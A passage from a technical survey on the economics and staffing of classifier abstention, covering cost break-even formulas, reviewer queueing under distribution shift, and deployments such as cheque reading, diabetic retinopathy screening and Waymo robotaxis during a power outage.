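In the running example from the first section, the system abstains on 5,700 of its 100,000 daily inputs and prevents at most 947 wrong labels, so e is at most 16.6%. Suppose a review costs $3, a wrong label costs $30 and the delay costs nothing. If reviewers get 3% of the cases wrong, the right-hand side is 13% and abstaining can save money. If they get 7% wrong, it is 17%, and letting the classifier label everything would cost less.

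The system also has to be cheaper than having people label every input. People would have handled the abstained inputs anyway, so any saving comes from the inputs that the system labels. If people would get a share h₀ of those inputs wrong, the saving disappears at an abstain rate of

r* = 1 − m / (c + (h₀ − s) × L)

With m at $0.30 and h₀ at 1%, a classifier with a selective risk of 2% saves money up to an abstain rate of 89%. If the selective risk is 9%, the limit falls to 50%, and if it is 11%, automation loses money at any abstain rate. The quality of the labels the classifier does assign therefore matters more here than the abstain rate, at least while the operator has enough reviewers.

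Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, put the comparison with an all-human process into one number:

value = (1 − r) × (accuracy − k × error rate)

Both rates cover only the inputs the system labels, and k is the number of correct labels needed to make up for one wrong label. A value of zero means the classifier is useless, and a negative value means it does harm. With the prices above and perfect reviewers, a correct label saves $3 and a wrong one loses $27, so k is 9. A well-calibrated classifier should label an input only if its confidence exceeds k/(k + 1), here 90%, which is Chow's rule again.

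Sayin and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers on reviews of a different product type from the one they were trained on. On reviews of electronics, the most accurate model was right 80.8% of the time, but its value was −0.35 at k = 8. A simple logistic regression was right 76.2% of the time and had a value of 0.05. The more accurate model was too confident about its errors, so too many of them passed the threshold. Abstaining more often moves the value towards zero but cannot change its sign unless the accuracy of the remaining labels also changes. The measure excludes running costs and delays.

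Accuracy is also a poor guide to how much human review a system needs. *READY or Not* compares 16 AI agents on 750 audits of patient records. Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5.

### Costs in content moderation

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, studied an early version of the problem, in which moderators can check only a fixed share of comments. They call e the review efficiency. If moderators never make mistakes, as in their simulation,

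system accuracy = classifier accuracy + share reviewed × review efficiency

For example, a classifier with 96% accuracy reaches 97.5% if moderators review 5% of comments with an efficiency of 30%.

Researchers trained classifiers to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages and also tested them on comments from news sites. A common practice was to review the comments with the highest predicted toxicity. Reviewing the comments with the most uncertain predictions, those with a predicted probability of toxicity near 50%, gave better overall results whatever share of comments was reviewed, from 0.1% to 20%. On the Wikipedia comments, changing which comments were reviewed helped more than any change of model.

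A standard classifier's AUROC for toxicity fell from 0.97 to 0.78 on the news comments. An operator watching only accuracy would have missed the decline, since accuracy rose from 92% to 96%, mainly because toxic comments were rarer there.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, attached dollar figures to the choice. The team, from the company Zefr and two Israeli universities, trained a small model to predict whether a language model's moderation label is right. It uses signals such as the probabilities of the possible answers and the language model's stated confidence. If the label looks too doubtful, a person reviews it. One test used about 900 labels that GPT-4o mini gave to English texts, 150 of them wrong:

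| Rule | Share reviewed | Published cost | Cost with each caught error counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every label | 0% | $127 | $127 |
| Review if the top two answers are close | 37% | $132 | about $231 |
| Review if the trained predictor doubts the label | 16% | $38 | about $127 |

The last column is recalculated because the published formula counts the savings from each caught error twice when compared with the $127 for trusting every label. It charges only for missed errors, which already leaves out the caught ones, and then subtracts the cost of the caught ones as well. The published scores imply that the predictor caught 105 of the 150 errors, so the double counting lowers the total by about $89.

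Counted this way, the predictor is still about $100 cheaper than the older rule, but it saves little or nothing over trusting every label. In this study, a review costs roughly two thirds as much as an error, and about 71% of the reviewed labels were wrong, so the two sides of the condition for e are nearly equal. The predictor would save money if reviews cost less or errors cost more. Its F1 score of 94%, against 81% for the older rule, measures how well it recognizes correct labels, not how accurate the moderation is.

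### Abstain rates and costs on 15 datasets

The July 2026 benchmark by Singh and colleagues covers more kinds of decisions. Its datasets range from 937 satellite images of possible oil spills to 284,807 card payments, and the rare class makes up between 0.17% and 30% of the examples. The benchmark assigns a cost of 1 to a false positive and 10 to a false negative. The systems use conformal prediction and abstain unless the output set contains exactly one label.

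These are averages over all datasets and seven types of classifier. The published average costs appear to leave out the cost of reviews. If they included it, an average cost of 0.021 with 71.9% of inputs under review would mean that each review cost less than 0.03. The last column therefore adds a cost of 0.5 for each review.

| Method | Abstain rate | Published cost per input | With reviews at 0.5 each |
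|---|---|---|---|
| Always label, with a threshold tuned to the costs | 0% | 0.340 | 0.34 |
| One conformal threshold for both classes | 12.5% | 0.413 | 0.48 |
| A conformal threshold for each class | 38.3% | 0.143 | 0.33 |
| Class thresholds with cost-controlled abstention | 71.9% | 0.021 | 0.38 |

The method with the fewest costly errors is no longer the cheapest once reviews have a price. On these averages, it beats the tuned threshold only if a review costs less than 0.44, and the method above it only if a review costs less than 0.51. Singh and colleagues also report a more favourable result, in which cost-controlled abstention costs 0.313 per input and the tuned threshold costs 0.510, at a review price of 0.5. The size of the saving remains uncertain because the tuned threshold costs 0.340 in the averages but 0.510 in this result, and the review price cannot explain the difference, since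 the tuned threshold never abstains.

In a dataset of truck air-pressure system records, 1.7% of cases are failures, and the classifier sends 34.1% of cases to technicians, who would check about 20 cases for every failure in the data. Singh and colleagues calculate that this still cuts expected breakdown costs by 65% compared with the tuned threshold.

Most of these abstentions come from ambiguity. The average set sizes imply that the method with separate class thresholds output both labels for about 37% of inputs and an empty set, which indicates novelty, for only about 1%.

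### The queue behind the classifier

So far the cost of delay has been a fixed number, but it depends on how busy the reviewers are. Singh and colleagues describe the review stage with a standard queueing model, though they did not simulate it. If inputs arrive at a rate λ and the system abstains on a share r, reviews arrive at a rate λ × r. With k reviewers who each finish μ cases an hour, the share of time they are busy is

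ρ = λ × r / (k × μ)

The queue is stable only while ρ is below 1. Above that, cases arrive faster than people can finish them and the backlog grows without limit.

The running example produces 5,700 abstentions a day, or 237.5 an hour. If a reviewer finishes 10 cases an hour, 24 reviewers can finish 240 an hour, so they are busy 99% of the time. Keeping 24 people on duty around the clock takes about 100 full-time employees, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave.

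The waits below come from the same model, which assumes that cases arrive independently and review times vary randomly around six minutes. The last two columns apply when a shift in the inputs doubles abstentions for eight hours.

| Reviewers on duty | Time busy | Mean wait before review | Backlog after the eight hours | Time to clear it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 99% | 23 minutes | 1,880 cases | 31 days |
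| 26 | 91% | 1.5 minutes | 1,720 cases | 3 days |
| 30 | 79% | 9 seconds | 1,400 cases | 22 hours |

Adding two reviewers cuts the mean wait by more than 90%. During the shift, 475 cases arrive each hour, and 24 reviewers fall behind by 235 cases an hour. They take a month to clear the backlog because on an ordinary day they can review only 2.5 more cases an hour than arrive.

Spare capacity also raises the cost of each abstention. At $30 an hour per reviewer, a team of 24 costs $3.03 per abstention and a team of 30 costs $3.79. If a wrong label still costs $30 and reviewers are wrong on 3% of cases, the larger team raises the break-even value of e from 13.1% to 15.6%, just below the system's maximum of 16.6%.

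Small planning errors can overload a team with no slack. A calibration set of 1,000 inputs could easily leave the ID abstain rate at 6.4% instead of 5%, and the operator would then need at least 30 reviewers. Unfamiliar cases may also take longer than ambiguous ones. If each of the 800 daily OOD cases takes 12 minutes instead of six, total work rises by 14% and the operator needs at least 28 reviewers.

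### Abstentions that arrive together

The queueing model assumes that abstentions arrive independently of one another. Distribution shift breaks this assumption because a single change can cause many abstentions. When a hospital installs a new scanner, every scan from it may differ from the training data, and when a payment app launches, thousands of unusual payments can arrive on the same day.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model people who check AI output and use a classic approximation by Kingman to allow for bursts:

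mean wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (v_a + v_s)/2 × mean time per case

Here v_a measures how irregular the gaps between arrivals are, and v_s how irregular the review times are. Each is a variance divided by the squared mean, and both equal 1 in the staffing example. If we treat the 24 reviewers as a single worker who finishes a case every 15 seconds, the formula gives a mean wait of 24 minutes, close to the exact answer. If bursts raise v_a to 9, the mean wait rises to two hours, even though the average number of cases arriving stays the same.

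A long distribution shift is worse than irregular gaps between arrivals because it raises the arrival rate itself. Suppose abstentions double on one day in ten. The average is then 261 an hour, which is below the 270 that 27 reviewers can finish. On the bad day, however, the reviewers fall behind by 205 cases an hour, and the backlog of about 4,900 takes more than six days to clear. An operator should therefore base staffing on the abstain rates of the worst hours and days.

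The extra cases are also more valuable to review than the usual ones. In the running example, abstentions double if the OOD share of traffic rises from 2% to about 18%. OOD inputs then make up 64% of the queue instead of 14%, and e can reach 65% instead of 17%. Each review then prevents about four times as many errors as usual, when reviewers are least able to keep up.

### Reviewers' errors on hard cases and busy days

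The cost formula needs the reviewers' error rate on abstained inputs, which can be much higher than their usual rate. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A classifier had abstained on all 80 photographs, and its answers would have been right for half of them.

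With no information about the classifier, participants were right 58.4% of the time. When told the model had deferred, they were right 61.9% of the time, perhaps because they expected a hard photograph and looked more carefully. Showing them the classifier's answer made them less accurate on average. On photographs the classifier got wrong, participants who saw only its answer were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions.

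Individual volunteers had been right on about 96% of a broader set of these photographs. On all the photographs where the classifier abstained, its answer was right 57.7% of the time. Reweighting the participants' results to match that set suggests that people who did not see the classifier's answer would have been right about 60% of the time. By this estimate, e is 42% and h is 40%, so even free reviews by these participants would save little. Bondi and colleagues warn that the effects of the messages may differ for other tasks and for experts.

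They also estimate that an abstain rate of 1% reduces the monthly work from 302 hours to three. They get 302 hours by allowing ten seconds for every photograph. If easy photographs take one second, as they estimate, checking everything would take about 33 hours, and the saving would be about a tenth as large.

Heavy workloads could raise h further. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer who spends more time on one case makes every waiting case wait longer. As the queue grows, the best response is to check fewer AI outputs and to spend less time on those still checked. They assume that the chance of missing an error falls with review time t as

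p(t) = p_min + (p₀ − p_min) × e^(−κt)

where p₀ is the chance with no review, p_min is the lowest that review can achieve, κ measures the reviewer's skill, and e is the mathematical constant. Suppose p₀ is 20%, p_min is 2% and κ is 0.3 per minute. A six-minute review misses 5.0% of errors in this sense, leaving about 280 wrong results among 5,700 cases. A three-minute review leaves about 530. If each of these later takes 90 minutes to put right, halving the review time increases the total work per case from 10.5 to 11.4 minutes.

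Evidence from radiology suggests a milder effect. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling the reading rate increases omission errors by 25%. According to *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, radiologists' errors peak 10 to 12 hours into a shift, although findings about evenings and nights are inconsistent. At the hospital described in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, senior staff corrected emergency reports no more often at night than by day. Radiologists there wrote about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day, and the hospital enforced long rests between shifts. None of these studies measured people working through a classifier's abstentions, so the size of the effect on that work is still unknown.

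### What to do when there are too many abstentions

An operator who cannot hire more reviewers can cap the abstain rate, rank the queue, add another automatic stage or retrain the classifier. We can judge each remedy by its effect on the day when abstentions double to 475 an hour but 24 reviewers can finish only 240.

#### Capping the rate

Singh and colleagues cap the abstain rate by raising α, the share of each class for which the conformal sets may omit the true label. Some sets then shrink from two labels to one and no longer need review. Raising α also weakens the guarantee, so at an α of 20%, the sets have to contain the true label for only 80% of each class.

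This rule does not work when many unfamiliar inputs arrive. An empty set stays empty when α rises, and some single-label sets become empty too, so raising α far enough adds abstentions.

With a density model, the operator can cap abstentions by moving the threshold. This limits the reviewers' workload but gives up much of the protection against the shift. On the bad day, the system would have to label about 5,640 of the 11,400 inputs it would otherwise withhold, and if it picked them at random, about 3,600 of them would be OOD.

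Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, replace the fixed cap with a deferral penalty that rises as the queue grows. Their system learns its deferral rule during operation, whereas most methods learn one from stored data, as *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) points out. The penalty accounts for the expert's time and the extra waiting each deferral causes later. The system defers an answer only if the expected loss from error is higher than this penalty.

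The simulations used streams of 100,000 questions answered by small language models. An error cost 1, an expert's answer cost 0.25, and each round of waiting cost 0.03 per case. The expert finished a case in 35% of rounds. Without the waiting cost, the system should defer to the expert whenever the model's answer has less than a 75% chance of being right. With the waiting cost, the cutoff is at most 69% when the queue is empty, and it falls as the queue grows.

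For ambiguous cases, this rule is better than a fixed cap because it uses spare capacity on quiet days. But the theory assumes the mix of questions and the accuracy at each confidence level stay the same. Under distribution shift, a long queue can be a sign that the classifier has become less reliable, and the rule would then accept more of its answers.

#### Ranking the queue

Ranking lets reviewers see the most useful cases first. On the bad day they would still reach only about half of the cases sent to them, so the operator must decide whether the rest wait, get the classifier's label or get a default action.

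The choice of score strongly affects which inputs are reviewed first. Kivlichan and colleagues' uncertainty ranking puts inputs with a probability near 50% first and confident answers last, so the confidently mislabelled tumour scan would go near the bottom. A queue that contains both kinds of abstention needs a ranking that accounts for novelty and the harm a delay would do.

#### Adding a second automatic stage

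If a slower model can settle half of the abstentions, the number sent to reviewers falls from 475 an hour to 237.5, and the queue is just stable again. Suppose running this model costs $0.10 per abstention, a review costs $3 and an error costs $30. If the model gets 5% of the cases it settles wrong, compared with 3% for reviewers, using it saves $1.10 per abstention. If its error rate is 13%, using it loses $0.10 per abstention.

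The operator gives up some accuracy and pays to run the second model on every abstention, including those the second model passes on. The main risk is that both models fail on the same inputs. If they were trained on similar data, a scan unlike one model's training data will often be unlike the other's too. The second model therefore needs its own abstain region, and the share of cases it settles may fall during a shift.

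#### Retraining on reviewed cases

Retraining the classifier on the new inputs can remove the cause of the extra abstentions. On the bad day, reviewers finish 240 cases an hour, of which about 154 are OOD. Collecting 1,000 labelled OOD examples would take six and a half hours, and the backlog would grow by about 1,500 cases in that time. The developers would then need time to train and test the new classifier. The standard theory assumes that the correct answer arrives as soon as the system defers. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation (2024)*, the system's own deferrals delay the answers, so labels arrive most slowly when the queue is longest.

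Reviewed cases are also a biased sample, because accepted inputs yield no labels. Saketos and colleagues show how this can cause errors in a system that learns from its reviewers. If the first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the system starts accepting inputs at that level, receives no more labels for them and cannot correct its estimate of their accuracy. Their method therefore uses a pessimistic estimate until it has enough reviews, which makes it defer more inputs at the start.

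On medical exam questions, agreement among a model's repeated answers was a poor guide to whether they were right. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time. Treating the agreement rate as the probability of being right led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best version of their method. Retraining on reviewed abstentions does not remove the need for Vishwakarma and colleagues' random sample of accepted inputs.

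## Field observations: what happened when deployed systems abstained often

The estimates in the last section came from models and simulations. A few organizations have published what happened when systems in daily use abstained on a large share of their inputs. Their accounts are good evidence about workload, because an operator can count abstentions and see who deals with them, but weaker evidence about how many errors the abstentions prevented.

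### Cheque reading

*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes a neural network system that read the amounts on several million bank cheques a day. In lecture slides, LeCun (2005) reported that it read 50% of cheques correctly, misread 1% and rejected 49%. The system went into service in 1996 and processed an estimated 10% of all cheques written in the United States.

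The three shares add up to 100%, so the 1% is a share of all cheques. Among the cheques the system labels, the selective risk is 1/51, or about 2%.

Without the system, clerks would have to type in the amount on every cheque. At an abstain rate of 49%, it saves them from typing in 51 amounts per 100 cheques and makes one error. Leaving aside running costs and the clerks' own mistakes, it saves money as long as an error costs less than 51 times as much as typing in an amount. LeCun notes that the errors could be detected later in the process, which would have kept their cost down.

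The system learned to give the correct amount a high probability compared with other possible readings. That probability is low when a smudged digit could be a 1 or a 7, so most of the 49% is probably abstention due to ambiguity.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

In Thailand, abstentions created new work. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. They observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics and found that poorly equipped clinics had trouble producing photographs that met the system's thresholds for image quality.

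*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, reports that nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. The system's developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a set quality threshold.

Before the system arrived, nurses sent every photograph to a specialist elsewhere and waited up to ten weeks for an answer. The system could return a result within ten minutes, but a patient whose image it rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some of these patients had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing images to get them accepted. Each new attempt required another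 upload over a slow internet connection, which took 60 to 90 seconds per image according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*.

The same rejection rate would have overwhelmed a national programme. Thailand had 200 retinal specialists and about 4.5 million people with diabetes, and it aimed to screen 60% of them every year. If poor images led the system to refer a fifth of the 2.7 million people screened, each specialist would see 2,700 of them a year, or about 11 every working day, on top of treating patients with confirmed disease. This estimate is rough because the published share is of images, not patients.

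The researchers changed the rule for ungradable images during the study. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that eye specialists began to review each of these images alongside the patient's medical records before deciding on a referral. This saved patients unnecessary journeys without changing the threshold or the abstain rate, but it gave more work to the specialists, who were already the scarcest people in the system.

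In a larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, 31.5% of 7,651 patients were referred. That figure includes referrals for disease, low visual acuity and ungradable images, so it is not an abstain rate. Specialists checked every image as a safety measure, so the system could not yet reduce the number of images they read.

### Abstain rates in recent screening programmes

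Rates vary widely among newer programmes. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review of retinopathy screening, found that 3% to 24% of images were ungradable in the studies that reported a figure. Differences in both the photographs and the software contribute to this range, and their effects are easier to separate when people have judged the same images.

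Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, did this for 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, did the same at ten Danish general practices. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) covers 686 eyes photographed at an Indian health centre.

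| Where | Unit | Unusable according to the software | Unusable according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (IDx-DR software) | Patients | 33.3% | 29.1% |
| Denmark (RetinaLyze software) | Images | 0% | 18.6% |
| India | Eyes | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| One study in the 2025 review | Images | 36% | 16% |

The German figures include patients with missing photographs. IDx-DR itself rejected the images of 25.5% of patients, and another 7.8% had no images or an incomplete set. An ophthalmologist could use only slightly more of the same photographs, so a less cautious threshold would not have helped much. In the last study in the table, the software rejected more than twice as many images as the ophthalmologist did, so changing the threshold might have helped there.

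The Danish and Indian systems, by contrast, hardly ever abstained, although people found many of the images unusable. An operator who saw only the abstain rate would have thought these two programmes had the best photographs. In India, 21 of the 50 eyes that people could not grade had cataracts, but the software marked no eye with a cataract as ungradable.

In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of rejection in 875 patients at the German centre. Many of these patients were probably also in the larger study. Staff did not use drops to widen the pupils, and the software gave a result only 32% of the time when a patient's pupil was narrower than 3 mm. It rejected the images of about 60% of patients with a documented cataract that obscured the retina. Patients who got a result were 46 years old on average, while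 those whose images were rejected were 61, so older patients were more likely to need a second examination.

The photographer's skill mattered too. For one medical student, the share of rejected images fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months. The student examined only 86 patients, so the daily figures are rough, but they suggest that training can sometimes cut the abstain rate without changing the software. The study did not allow staff to retake rejected photographs. A clinic that allows retakes should have fewer abstentions but longer appointments.

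Many accuracy studies leave out patients whose images are ungradable. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a systematic review, cites a count of nearly 31 studies that excluded ungradable images from their results. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a 2026 study in Liberia, also excludes them from its accuracy figures.

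In the German data, IDx-DR detected 90.2% of patients with more than mild disease among those who got a result. The rate falls to 52.7% when the many patients with the disease who never got a result are included.

### What the rejected images contained

The German study is unusually informative because an ophthalmologist examined every patient, including those without a result. Poschkamp and colleagues also ran a second program, RetCAD, on the stored photographs. RetCAD flagged images from 7% of patients as too poor to use but still gave each of them a disease score. The table shows what would have happened if the clinic had referred everyone with a positive result or no result. The two middle columns are calculated from the published totals.

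| System | Referred without a result | Referred with a positive result | All referrals | Moderate or severe cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 571 | 329 | 900 | 18 |
| RetCAD, maker's threshold | 98 | 271 | 369 | 80 |
| RetCAD, lower threshold | 98 | 668 | 766 | 15 |

Almost two thirds of IDx-DR's referrals, 571 patients, came from missing or rejected images. The published rates imply that 130 of these patients, or 23%, had more than mild disease, compared with 16% of the patients who got a result. The lack of a result was therefore a reason for concern in itself, and sending all these patients home would have left those 130 undiagnosed.

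IDx-DR gives no disease grade for a rejected image, so nobody can tell how many of these patients it would have graded correctly. The figure of 130 therefore can't be treated as the number of errors that abstaining prevented. For 133 of the 571, IDx-DR never had a full set of photographs to grade.

With a lower disease threshold, RetCAD would have caused 134 fewer referrals than IDx-DR and missed about as many cases, while scoring even the images it flagged. This suggests that a clinic can sometimes replace abstentions with a more cautious disease threshold. However, the comparison is biased in RetCAD's favor because Poschkamp and colleagues chose the lower threshold using the same patients they tested it on. RetCAD's totals also appear to leave out flagged patients with negative scores, although its maker advises referring them.

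The Danish results allow a direct estimate of the errors among poor images, because the software labelled all of them. Krogh and colleagues calculated accuracy twice, first on 336 images and then without the 62 that people had judged unusable. The difference between the two sets of counts gives the software's results on the poor images alone:

| | Images | Missed cases | False alarms | Error rate |
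|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable | 274 | 3 | 29 | 11.7% |
| Unusable | 62 | 2 | 2 | 6.5% |
| All | 336 | 5 | 31 | 10.7% |

The software had a lower error rate on the 62 poor images than on the good ones. Abstaining on all 62 would have prevented four wrong labels, but it would also have withheld 58 correct ones and slightly raised the selective risk. The error rate was probably lower because the software looks for red spots on the retina and reports a healthy eye if it finds none. A blurred photograph shows few spots, and most of these patients were healthy, so the label was usually right by luck.

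Abstaining would still have removed two of the five missed cases, and patients whose disease is missed can lose their sight. With only 19 diseased eyes in the study, chance could easily account for a difference of one or two cases. The calculation does show that a bad photograph is not the same as a wrong label, so the number of rejected images is a poor substitute for the number of errors prevented.

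### When doctors can overrule the software

In *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues (2025) followed the screening programme at the University Hospital of Navarre in Spain from 2015 to 2023. In July 2020 the hospital introduced NaIA-RD, software that recommends a referral if it detects more than mild disease or classifies the main photograph as ungradable. General practitioners read every photograph and also see the software's recommendation.

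The ungradable share rose from 12.2% in 2019 to 20.9% in 2021, then fell to 7% in 2023. The researchers calculated the 2019 figure afterwards from stored images. The share with signs of disease changed much less, so the swing came from the photographs rather than the patients' health. In 2021, the software recommended referring 35% of patients.

The doctors' referrals did not rise with these recommendations. Over the whole period after the launch, they accepted 98% of the software's recommendations not to refer but only 49% of its recommendations to refer. One doctor accepted 23% of the referral recommendations and another 87%, although both saw random patients from the same population. The second doctor's patients were more than three times as likely to have an in-person eye examination.

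To check whether the doctors were right to overrule the software, an ophthalmologist reviewed 328 of the disputed cases without seeing the earlier decisions and would have referred 93% of them. Pinto and colleagues had picked cases in which the doctor saw mild disease, so the result provides little evidence about the ungradable photographs. It remains unclear whether the doctors who ignored the warnings about those photographs saved patients an unnecessary visit or missed disease.

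Pinto and colleagues also estimated the workload if the software had worked alone since 2020. People would have read 6,125 sets of photographs instead of 26,318, a reduction of more than three quarters. But ophthalmologists would have read all 6,125, about 80% more than the roughly 3,360 they actually read after general practitioners had filtered out the rest.

The software's image-quality threshold also rejected a larger share of gradable photographs from other hospitals. It rejected about 4% of those in the developers' validation set, but 38% of those in a public dataset they had not used for training. A hospital that adopted the software without recalibrating it could face many times the planned number of abstentions.

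### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

Screening programmes can usually let a patient wait, but a car stopped in the middle of a junction soon gets in the way. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. The robotaxi company Waymo gave its own account in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. On the day of a power outage in San Francisco, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. The surge of requests created a backlog, and some replies came so late that the waiting cars added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes several cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

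Waymo hasn't published the number of requests, the waiting times or the number of people answering. The total work may have been small. If one crossing in ten had led to a request and each request had taken a minute to answer (both figures are invented), the day's requests would have taken less than 12 hours to answer. They were hard to handle because they arrived together, as in the queueing examples.

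Stanford's Center for Internet and Society also pointed out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might have had to free particular cars before the rest could move, so answering requests in order of arrival would not necessarily have cleared the street. Most queueing models assume that waiting cases don't interfere with one another.

Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in groups. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked during smaller outages. Waymo then changed the rule and began giving all its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation.

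This change should reduce the number of requests, but Waymo's account doesn't show whether it makes the cars safer. Judging that would require knowing how often a person's answer differed from what the car was about to do. If people nearly always confirmed the car's plan, the requests prevented few mistakes and removing them loses little protection, but if people often corrected it, the new rule gives up some protection for speed.

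### Missing evidence on density triggers

None of these deployments has a published abstain rate for a density or distance score. Most of the eye-screening systems abstained because of poor image quality, and the cheque reader probably abstained because of low confidence. Waymo describes its requests as a precaution and doesn't say which score triggers them.

An image-quality check overlaps with novelty detection, since a badly blurred photograph is unlike the training data. But a quality check would accept a sharp photograph of an eye disease that the classifier has never seen, while a good density model might reject it. An operator therefore can't use the rejection rates from Thailand and Germany to determine how often a density model would abstain in the same clinics.

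Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain where an out-of-distribution detector would fit in a vehicle. The vehicle's designers specify the conditions in which it may operate, and a monitor checks whether it has left them. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese road sign is outside those conditions, while a rare European sign is inside them even though the car may have seen too few examples to recognize it. San Francisco's dark traffic lights were like the rare European sign, unusual but within the conditions Waymo had planned for. A density model would have been correct to flag them, but the flags would have added to the backlog.

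Some operators monitor for unfamiliar data without letting it trigger abstentions. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a trial in which a team ran a cancer-detection system at 12 screening sites in London. The team monitored the system for distribution shifts, but the results did not affect patients' care. During the study, they adjusted its thresholds after observing how many women it would recall for further tests. A trial like this could measure a density model's abstain rate before anyone has to handle the abstentions.

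Operators may also run an abstain rule without measuring its trade-offs. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) describes a running system in which a language model reads several documents about a case one at a time. For each document, the model proposes a label or reports that the evidence is insufficient. A label from a long document with a supporting explanation counts 1.0, and weaker evidence counts 0.3 or nothing. The system outputs a label once its total reaches 1.0. Wu set the weights and threshold by hand rather than fitting them to data, and reports no risk–coverage curve.

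The threshold is fixed, but its effect depends on the number of documents. Suppose each document has a 20% chance of supporting the same wrong label at full weight, independently of the others. The system then outputs that label in 20% of cases with one document and 74% of cases with six. Wu shows that the total ignores documents that don't support a label, although they are evidence against it. In one example, a label has a 39% chance of being right if two of three documents support it and about a 0.1% chance if two of six do, but the total is the same in both cases.

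The system therefore abstains less often on cases with more documents, and it can make more errors on them. An operator who saw the abstain rate fall as case files grew longer might think the system had improved. Wu derives a replacement that also counts the silent documents, but the running system does not use it yet.
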